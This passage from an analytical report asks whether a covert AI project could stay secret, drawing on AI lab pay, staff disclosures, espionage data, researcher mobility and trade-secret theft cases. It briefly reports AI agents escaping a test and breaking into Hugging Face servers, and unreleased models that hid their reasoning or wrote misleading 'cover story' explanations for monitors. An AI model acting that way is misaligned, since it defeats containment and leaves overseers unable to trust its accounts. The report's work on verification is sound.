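So far, p has been independent of N. In practice, the people running a secret project choose its size, and their choice affects who joins and what members risk. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical study named after Britain's National Health Service, models people deciding whether to join a coalition that conceals its actions. If each of m members has a chance ρ of disclosing the secret, it survives with probability (1 − ρ)^m. Members gain if the secret survives and are harmed if it doesn't. Joining is worthwhile only if the gain times the chance of survival exceeds the harm times the chance of exposure.

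Suppose the gain and the harm are equal, so that people join only if the secret is more likely than not to be kept. If each member has a 5% chance of disclosing it, the coalition can have at most 13 members. If an amnesty for people who confess raises that chance to 10%, the limit falls to six. According to the study, a rational coalition recruits only the minimum it needs, because every extra member adds risk without making success more likely.

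This result is about incentives and doesn't measure real groups, but it complicates the evidence from history. If careful conspirators keep their groups small, small groups will tend to have careful members, and their secrets may last as much because of that care as because of the groups' size. A covert AI project also couldn't shrink as freely as the groups in the model, because the research probably takes at least a few hundred people.

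Recruitment itself risks exposing a secret. Hagen mentions a paper on accounting fraud in which Dai and Handley-Schachler observe that someone asked to join a fraud may report it. People who turn down a job on a covert project may therefore know about it without ever having worked on it.

Cutting an existing team may not help either. Grimes considers a group that loses half its members every five years, and supposes that the resulting panic makes those who remain more likely to talk, so that p doubles over the same period. The product of N and p then stays constant, and the yearly risk doesn't fall. The example also assumes that people who are removed can no longer talk, which is true if they are dead but not if they have only lost their jobs.

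There is little direct evidence on how loyalty affects the rate. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who thought professional secret-keepers were more reliable than political operatives. That is plausible, but it is one insider's opinion. Ross knows of no empirical study showing that big secrets come out even when the people involved have strong reasons to keep them, and doubts that anyone could run one. Researchers would have to recruit people who are good at deception and expose them to life-changing penalties for talking, which no ethics board would approve.

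The effect of colleagues watching one another is just as uncertain. In a team of 50, people are more likely to notice that somebody is unhappy or copying files, and if a document gets out, investigators have only 50 suspects. Both should discourage leaks. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues propose that every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that someone who reports something doesn't stand out. But close colleagues also share their doubts, and people in a small team may find out sooner that others also think the project is wrong.

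## Does high pay keep AI staff quiet?

High pay seems to discourage AI researchers from criticizing their employers by name while they still work there. It does much less to stop them from talking to reporters anonymously, and it can help them speak openly after they leave.

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. These awards equaled 46.2% of the company's revenue. The average for 18 technology companies is about 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Employees also receive salaries, which start above $200,000 for many OpenAI jobs.

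The company's London office pays even more. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) takes its figures from the office's accounts for 2025, when it had 110 employees. The average salary was about £794,000, and share awards made up about two-thirds of total staff costs. Some of the employees work in sales or government affairs. According to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Guardian, researchers get the highest pay, so the average probably understates what they earn.

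The largest reported offers are less certain. Wilkins writes in *Well Stocked* that companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes over a billion, to poach top experts in 2025. That July, Meta was reportedly offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an Anthropic co-founder both confirmed that Meta was making large offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. In November 2026, the investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in shares over four years. His claim, repeated in 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026), is hardly more reliable than gossip.

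Chinese companies pay less, except at the very top. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an ordinary model researcher at a big company earns 2 to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $300,000 to $450,000). A handful of people in each company's model team can earn more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million).

### How shares tie people to an employer

Employees usually earn their shares in installments, often over four years. Shares already earned are called vested, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the rest. For example, a researcher one year into a four-year, $6 million grant has $1.5 million in vested shares and would give up $4.5 million by leaving.

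Unvested shares give employees more reason to stay when the company's value rises. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $830 billion in February 2026, and by October it was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If the share price rose in proportion, the unvested $4.5 million would have become about $7.6 million, and a new employer would have to match the higher figure.

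Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Employees may have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy some of their shares. The company can decide who takes part, which gives it some hold over former employees. If a larger firm hires a startup's leaders without buying the startup, the remaining employees' options may be worthless.

A stock market listing loosens this tie. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, whereas Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list that year. Companies usually bar employees from selling for some months after a listing, but Anthropic's staff should then be able to sell vested shares without the company arranging the sale. If hard-to-sell shares keep people quiet, Anthropic's former employees should become more outspoken over the next year or two than OpenAI's. This would be a rough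 test, because the companies differ in other ways.

Most of Anthropic's researchers probably still have a lot of unvested equity, since their median time at the company is only 0.8 years, according to data cited by 宁. That short tenure mostly reflects hiring rather than turnover. In the same data, the research staff grew by a net 150% or so, apparently over a year. At that rate, at least 60% of them would have joined within the year even if nobody had left.

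Contracts also limit what employees can say. Confidentiality terms typically forbid them to reveal company secrets, even after they leave. A non-disparagement clause goes further by forbidding criticism, even if it is based on public information.

### What a leaker stands to lose

The argument that high pay keeps staff quiet rests mainly on the unvested shares. If the researcher with $4.5 million at stake thinks there is a 20% chance of being caught and dismissed for leaking, the expected loss is $900,000. A bribe would have to be larger than that to leave the researcher better off, even before counting the risk of prison. A leaker who is never caught could still lose money if the disclosure lowers the company's share price.

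But the competition for staff that drives up these packages also means a researcher can recover some of the loss by joining a rival. If a rival would replace 80% of the researcher's lost shares, the expected loss falls to $180,000. Well-known researchers can find new jobs quickly. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, on July 27, and that word of her move to OpenAI came two days later. A rival might be warier of someone fired for leaking, so 80% is probably too high for a known whistleblower.

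Wealth also makes a job less necessary. Someone with several million dollars in vested shares can resign, pay a lawyer and go without a salary for years. A Hanford electrician who quit in 1944 couldn't have done that. New researchers have yet to earn most of their share grants and may have little saved, so they have the strongest financial reason to keep quiet.

Pay also affects who applies. 新智元 quotes an internal warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. Such people might be less likely to sacrifice their shares over a safety concern, and they might be easier for a competitor to win over with money. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the first matters more to a treaty inspector.

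Competition for staff also causes leaks. 智能涌现 describes job interviews as the most common way that details of how to train a model get out. Some candidates explain how their team works before they have an offer. An employer that raises pay to keep its staff encourages competitors to do the same, and each round of raises gives researchers another reason to interview. But a candidate trying to impress a competitor has no reason to report a treaty violation, and good reason to hide any part they played in one.

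### What AI staff have disclosed

In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a confidential agreement never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned that April and refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The news site Vox published the terms in May. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back vested shares, so Kokotajlo kept his.

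He ended up losing nothing by refusing to sign, but he couldn't have known that at the time. Other people did sign, and the terms might have stayed secret for longer if everyone had. The threat probably worked on most people and failed because one person was willing to accept a very large loss.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, but some who had left gave theirs. The sample is small, but this is what we would expect if unvested shares and the fear of dismissal keep current staff from speaking openly. In July, anonymous OpenAI insiders complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

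In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) adds that the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1 and described the alleged offense as sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

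Korbak wrote that the stated reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in their published letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly exactly what the researchers had shared, so an outsider can't tell whether they broke a reasonable rule.

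The dismissed employees presumably lost their unvested shares along with their jobs, though neither side has given a figure. Dismissal also removed much of their financial reason to keep quiet. A week after the first report, they posted their letter to OpenAI's safety committees on X. They wrote in it that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The case is worrying for treaty inspectors because METR was an outside investigator that the company had invited in. Staff who see colleagues dismissed after dealing with one outside investigator may say less to the next, even when they have permission to talk.

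Staff can also speak out when they resign. IT之家 reports that an OpenAI safety lead left in October 2026, saying that the company's culture was broken and that AI companies were far from cautious enough. This was an opinion about the company, not a leak of secrets, and sharing such an opinion is legal if no non-disparagement clause forbids it.

The dismissals did not stop insiders from talking to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen people had described the companies' internal debates to Axios less than eight weeks after the dismissals became public. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations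 for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

Mills named none of these sources, and there is no public sign that any has been punished. Some were outside the companies. If just 12 were current employees and the two companies employed 10,000 people in total, both of which are guesses, then about 1.2 in every 1,000 employees talked for this one article. That is about five times the highest yearly leak rate that Grimes estimated from American scandals. Plenty of employees are evidently willing to talk despite high pay.

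The sources also revealed the kind of information an inspector would want. A government that had banned models above a certain capability would have learned from the Axios article that two companies might hold some, though a rival developer could hardly use the article to copy a model, since it gives no training methods. The sources seem to have shared a worry and spoken at about the same time, which fits the earlier point that people in a group do not leak independently.

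Some of the most detailed releases were accidental. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Days later, the company published about 512,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, by including the wrong file in a routine update. Anthropic blamed human error both times. It lost control of the code almost at once because people copied it, but the code did not include the model itself.

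Pay does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because the employees responsible didn't choose to leak anything. Carelessness also caused most of the Manhattan Project's leaks. A covert project that publishes no products would avoid the two ways Anthropic's material got out, though its staff could still misdirect an email or lose a laptop.

### Why Americans have spied

The best data on motives for disclosing secrets come from convicted or identified spies, though secretly helping a foreign government is very different from talking to a reporter. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for a US Defense Department research center, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses in that period and classifies each person's only or primary motive using published sources.

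| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Other | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause first, and "disgruntlement" means resentment, usually about treatment at work. Money was the main motive for 63% of the people who began in the 1980s, but for 37% of those who began after 1989. Divided loyalties were the main motive for 35% of this later group. Most of the group had more than one motive. Of the 22 people with only one, nine had divided loyalties and seven were motivated by money.

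Part of this change comes from how Herbig defines espionage. The study includes leaks to the public, economic espionage and breaches of export controls, which make up a larger share of the recent cases than of earlier ones. For example, it includes Edward Snowden, although he gave documents to journalists rather than to a foreign intelligence service.

The recent figures also depend on when the researchers counted. The Washington Times (2008) described an earlier version of the data, in which ideology or allegiance was the main motive for 17 of the 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990, and money for 10. Nine years later money was ahead by one person, which is too small a gap to mean much. Taylor and Snow (2010), in an article on Cold War spies, thought that money and disgruntlement were becoming more important and ideology less so. That trend fits the 1980s much better than the period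 since 1990.

Spying has paid badly. Since 1990, 68% of the offenders received no money. Across the whole period, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could pass anything on, and another quarter acted out of conviction and did not ask for payment. Only four people are known to have made a million dollars from spying, and all of them began before 1990.

James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 papers for a Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008, at $800 to $1,500 each. He later took a Pentagon job with top-secret clearance and put classified information into some of the papers. He earned at most $45,000 in all, about 11 days' worth of the average OpenAI employee's share awards in 2025. A payment that small would hardly tempt a frontier researcher, but a foreign service could offer much more for a valuable model.

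If very high pay had prevented every case since 1990 in which money was the main motive, 42 of the 67 people would still have spied. If the same wealth had made people with other motives 60% more likely to act, perhaps because they could afford lawyers or a life abroad, the total would be back to about 67. Nobody knows whether wealth has this effect. The data show that money is one motive among several, but they can't be used to estimate how much a pay rise reduces the risk, because they cover only spies who were caught and don't include equally well-informed colleagues who earned more or less.

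### Would the same people keep quiet in a classified project?

A government that took over frontier AI work would probably pay less than OpenAI does. It could match the salaries, but a secret state project has no shares that could rise in value if it succeeded. Researchers would lose their strongest financial reason to stay, and would keep the shares they had already earned. Resentment over a large pay cut imposed by the government could also lead someone to leak.

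Criminal penalties would replace some of the lost deterrent, because some rich people who wouldn't mind losing a job would still fear a year in prison. An AI company can dismiss or sue a leaker, and in serious cases prosecutors may bring charges for stealing trade secrets. Only 4% of the espionage-related offenders in Herbig's recent group avoided prison. Sentences have become shorter, though, with 42% of that group receiving between one and five years, compared with 12% of the earliest group.

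Screening helps too, but it works best on things that leave records, such as debts and foreign contacts. It is worse at finding people who have no objection to the project yet but will develop one after a frightening test result. A shortage of qualified people would also weaken screening, as it did when Groves overruled the security objections to Oppenheimer. A recruiter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run. If so, a project that rejected 20 of them over doubtful loyalties would lose a tenth of the national supply.

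Even so, people with access to classified information rarely betray it. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 ever commit treason. But that average includes huge numbers of people who know nothing a foreign government would pay for. The five known atomic spies were about one in 400 of the people who may have known the Manhattan Project's purpose. The core team of a secret AI project would be much more like the people who knew that purpose than like the average clearance holder.

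The low figure also comes mostly from programs whose staff thought their work was legal and justified. In a project that broke a treaty, some staff might believe they had a duty to report it. Pasechnik and Mirzayanov both held senior jobs in the Soviet weapons programs and spoke out, although they risked losing far more than company shares.

Classifying the work would probably stop more staff from talking anonymously to the press than high pay has. The two dozen people who spoke to Axios risked their jobs, and far fewer would have spoken if they had faced prison. Classification would likely have less effect on the most determined whistleblowers, since people like Kokotajlo have shown that they will accept a large loss.

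High pay could also make such a project harder to hide at the start, because many of the researchers it needed would already have earned enough to turn it down after hearing what the work was.

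## Does an internationally mobile workforce make defection more likely?

An internationally mobile workforce makes know-how more likely to reach a rival country, mostly through researchers who legally move abroad. Mobility helps treaty inspectors much less, because these researchers usually share what they know with a new employer, who has little reason to tell the inspectors.

### Where top AI researchers train and work

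Talent studies usually sample authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and look up where they earned their first degrees and where they work now. The first degree is a rough guide to country of origin. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, did this for 2019 and 2022. The Economist did the same for 2025 with almost 4,000 authors.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
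| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | About a third | 58% | 68% |

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) also gives most of the figures for 2019 and 2022. Nearly half of top researchers still come from China, as MacroPolo found, but far more of them now work there. A newer study by the think tank Carnegie China found the same trend. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

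Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model. Chinese academics often need them for promotion, whereas many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little. The Economist therefore also looked up 483 contributors to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The share among researchers may be higher, because the list includes marketing and design staff. When Meta set up a "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list.

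DeepSeek's staff have much weaker ties abroad. In June 2026, Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had spent time at an American institution, and most of them are now in China.

### Who is moving, and in which direction

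Most Chinese researchers who came to the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

Ten departures among 100 researchers in six years is about 1.7% a year. If the roughly 72 people on the GPT-5 list with Chinese degrees left for China at that rate, OpenAI would lose about one of them a year. The estimate is crude because many of the 100 researchers were academics, and OpenAI pays far more than a university. But 1.7% is about 70 times Grimes's highest yearly leak rate, so an AI company should expect to lose know-how through legal emigration much more often than through whistleblowing.

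Those who return can matter a great deal. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at Chinese technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later started Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Returning has also become more common. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

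Fewer people are arriving in the United States to replace them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. Arrivals were therefore still at 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, so the decline was gradual until then. Fortune (2026) reports that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

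China has had little success in attracting foreign researchers, despite a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). An American company may have dozens of employees with relatives and former classmates in China, while a Chinese company has few with similar ties to the United States. Chinese intelligence therefore has more people to approach through personal contacts than American intelligence does. An inspector looking into an American project would have the same advantage over one looking into a Chinese project.

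### Soviet scientists and Manhattan Project émigrés

Soviet weapons scientists had almost no chance to leave, and Pasechnik could defect only because he was on a rare trip abroad. A dissatisfied AI researcher in California or London can resign and be in another country the next week.

The Manhattan Project was more like today's AI industry in that it depended on people born abroad. Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first nuclear reactor, came from Italy. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, came from Germany. Of the five atomic spies described earlier, Fuchs was also born in Germany, and the other four were born in the United States. A rule against foreign-born staff would have kept out one of the five spies, but also Fermi and Bethe.

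Most of the émigrés also had strong personal reasons to want Germany defeated, and those from countries under Nazi or Fascist rule could hardly go home. A Chinese researcher in the United States today may have no quarrel with the Chinese government and can take a good job near family in China. Moving to the rival country is therefore easier than it was for Fermi, though moving home is normal and usually involves no betrayal.

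### What a researcher can take along

Researchers who change jobs take their ideas with them. Someone who knows which of three training methods worked at their old company can save a new employer months of experiments without copying any files. Researchers also take tacit knowledge, such as how to recognize that a training run is going wrong. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A rival with stolen designs would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists mainly in engineers' heads.

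Files are more precise than memory, but copying them leaves evidence. The most valuable file contains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without knowing how it was trained. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says such files are on the order of terabytes and trivial to copy for someone with unrestricted access. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organization RAND, told the magazine that most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights. A company can therefore withhold the weights from most of its staff, but it can't withhold ideas in the same way.

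Most moves are ordinary job changes, in which people take only what they remember. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's models, in about a year. Roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, a competitor. Nobody appears to have accused them of theft, but Tencent must have learned a lot about how ByteDance works. These moves were within China, so the know-how did not go to a rival state.

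A job move becomes theft when someone takes protected files or reveals trade secrets. State recruitment programs make it harder to tell ordinary moves, theft and espionage apart, because a government can openly offer a returning scientist a salary and a grant without asking for anything secret. China's Qiming Plan offers a salary of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus research money and help with housing. The salary is less than a tenth of what OpenAI's average employee received in shares in 2025, so it alone is unlikely to attract people from the top American companies.

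Governments can also use threats, and a threat against a relative could work on a researcher who would refuse a bribe. Lohn describes Chinese recruitment as combining rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program for scientists, with coercion, such as Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring people back to China.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft from an AI company is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors eventually counted more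 than 1,000 files, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

In June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent program in Shanghai. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, almost two years after the first uploads.

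A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

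Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

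In October the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities tied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that invests in startups, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). But the theft may have done Google little harm. Ding's lawyer argued at the trial that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

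Ding's case looks more like theft by an ambitious founder than recruitment by a state. He sought out the Shanghai program himself, and the court found no proof that he was working for the Chinese government. He worked on computing infrastructure, which shows that a company must guard against more people than its model designers. The files he took described how to train and run large models, but the jury's findings don't mention any model weights.

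Sentences in similar cases outside AI have been harsher. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files on missile detection and related military technology, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Gong's files described technology for defending the United States. Still, a year in prison might not deter someone who expects to build a billion-dollar company.

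Other cases show that state money can encourage theft even without an intelligence officer. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* describes Yu Long, an engineer in the American aerospace industry who joined the Thousand Talents Program. The program asked him for documents to support his application, and he supplied some from his employer. The authorities arrested him in 2014 after he tried to fly to China with papers on fighter jet engines. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, took secrets about can coatings that had cost several companies about $120 million to develop. She photographed her computer screen to get around the security software. A covert AI project would face the same problem, because someone can photograph a page of training notes with a phone without using the network.

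These convictions don't show that Chinese researchers in general are a risk. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many prominent indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed when investigators looked further. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Unfounded suspicion can push people to leave and take their knowledge with them.

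### Travel limits, vetting and export rules

China has responded partly by restricting travel. Journalists reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign companies and intelligence services to recruit Chinese staff. They would also block the route that Pasechnik used, which would help a government hide a treaty violation. But China has reason to want these limits even if it isn't violating a treaty, so an inspector couldn't treat them as evidence of a violation.

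If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, American export law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a license. This rule exempts permanent residents and published research. It can therefore limit who sees an advanced chip design, but it doesn't cover a citizen or permanent resident who later moves abroad with an idea.

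A classified project would go much further, because the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. Checks can take months or years and may include interviews with friends and relatives. Staff would still be monitored after being cleared. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. Many AI researchers would refuse to work under these conditions. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

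AI Frontiers suggests that a secret project might be unable to get security clearances for a large share of the people it wanted, because nearly half of the world's top researchers come from China. But most of those researchers now work in China, so that is the wrong figure for an American project. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% took their first degree in China and about 35% in the United States. The table starts with 1,000 of these authors and assumes, for illustration, that 20% of those eligible would accept a job in a secret project.

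| Who may join | Eligible researchers | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 1,000 | 200 |
| Anyone without a Chinese first degree | 650 | 130 |
| Only people with an American first degree | 350 | 70 |

The country where someone earned their first degree is a poor proxy for nationality, since some people with Chinese degrees are now American citizens and some with American degrees are foreigners. But a strict ban would clearly remove well over half of the pool, and each remaining candidate would then be more difficult to reject, as Oppenheimer was. Excluding a group that produces some spies could therefore lead to less strict vetting of everyone else.

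The loss at a particular company might be smaller. Removing everyone with a Chinese degree from the GPT-5 list would leave about 411 of 483 people, more than enough for a core team if the most important people were among those who remained. A similar rule against foreign ties would probably hurt DeepSeek more than its reputation for home-grown talent suggests, since only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven of its main papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China.

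Excluded researchers would also take their skills elsewhere, possibly to Chinese companies. Lohn argues that American policies have already helped China recruit by driving away foreign talent, and advises Congress to make the country more welcoming. In 2025, for example, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' links to China.

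### What silence revealed in 1942

A small group of well-known experts is easy to watch, so hiring them can reveal a secret project. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flyorov visited a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no published response, and he noticed that the leading American and British researchers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, had stopped publishing about it.

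Flyorov concluded from the silence that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April. American physicists had indeed agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on fission so that Germany could not learn from them. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence from its sources in Britain, so Flyorov's letter mainly confirmed a suspicion. But he had reached his conclusion by noticing what was missing from published journals, without help from any insider.

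The silence was informative because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the first year after its discovery. The subject then almost vanished from the American journals. The physicists' absence from their universities was easier to explain, since many scientists had left for other war work, such as radar.

American intelligence also watched individual scientists. In December 1944 it sent Moe Berg, a baseball player turned spy, to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture did not suggest this, so Berg left him alone. An agent could learn something by attending a lecture because so few people were capable of leading a German bomb project.

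### Would anyone notice missing AI researchers today?

Someone in Flyorov's position today would learn much less from the journals, because frontier AI companies already publish little about their methods. According to Analytics Drift's summary of Stanford's 2026 report, an index of how much AI developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 in one year. Eighty of the 95 most notable models of 2025 came out without their training code.

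Suppose an intelligence service follows 1,000 leading researchers, and a secret project recruits 50 of them, who all stop publishing. If 5% of researchers in the field normally publish nothing in a given year, the number publishing nothing would rise from 50 to about 97. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 14 or so, so analysts would see at once that something had happened. If 40% normally publish nothing, 20 of the recruits would have published nothing anyway, so the number would rise from 400 to only about 430, which chance could explain.

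People leave other traces, though. Reporters named several of the engineers who left ByteDance for Tencent and gave their new positions. Colleagues notice when someone stops attending conferences or gives vague answers about a new job. DeepSeek's contributor lists show who has left the company. If ten of the 31 people who contributed to all its main papers were missing from the next one, an outsider could find that out in an afternoon.

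A careful government could avoid much of this. It could have the researchers' current employer run the secret project internally, so that nobody changed jobs. It could keep their names on published papers, since a name in a list of hundreds is weak evidence of what someone did that year. It could also hire people nobody is watching yet. According to the data firm Digital Science, 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, and none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, which surprised DeepSeek's rivals in January 2025, held a foreign degree.

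Watching known researchers therefore works best against a project assembled quickly from several employers, and would probably fail against one inside a single large company that was already secretive. The decline in international movement also makes secret projects somewhat harder to detect, because a recruit who has never studied or worked abroad has no foreign colleagues to notice their absence. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst, Li, who expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less.

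### Who finds out when someone moves

Whether a departure exposes a covert project depends on who hears about it. The table shows the likely audience for each kind of movement.

| Movement | What the person brings | Who learns first | Would inspectors hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job change within a country | Ideas and tacit knowledge | A competing company | Rarely, though the move itself may be public |
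| Legal move to a rival country | Ideas and tacit knowledge | A foreign company or university | Only if the person or the new employer speaks up |
| Theft to start a business | Files | The thief and perhaps investors | Possibly, if the case reaches court |
| Espionage in place | Files and a continuing account of the work | A foreign intelligence service | Only if that service shares what it knows |
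| Defection to a foreign government | A first-hand account of the program | The host government | Probably, if the host wants to expose the program |
| Recruitment into a secret project | Skills | The project's managers | Only if somebody notices the absence |

A rival state that discovers a violation may have good reasons to keep quiet. Revealing the violation could expose the source, and American prosecutors gave up on charging Theodore Hall for much the same reason. The rival might prefer to copy the secret work, or might also be breaking the agreement. A covert project could therefore leak to another government for years without inspectors finding out.

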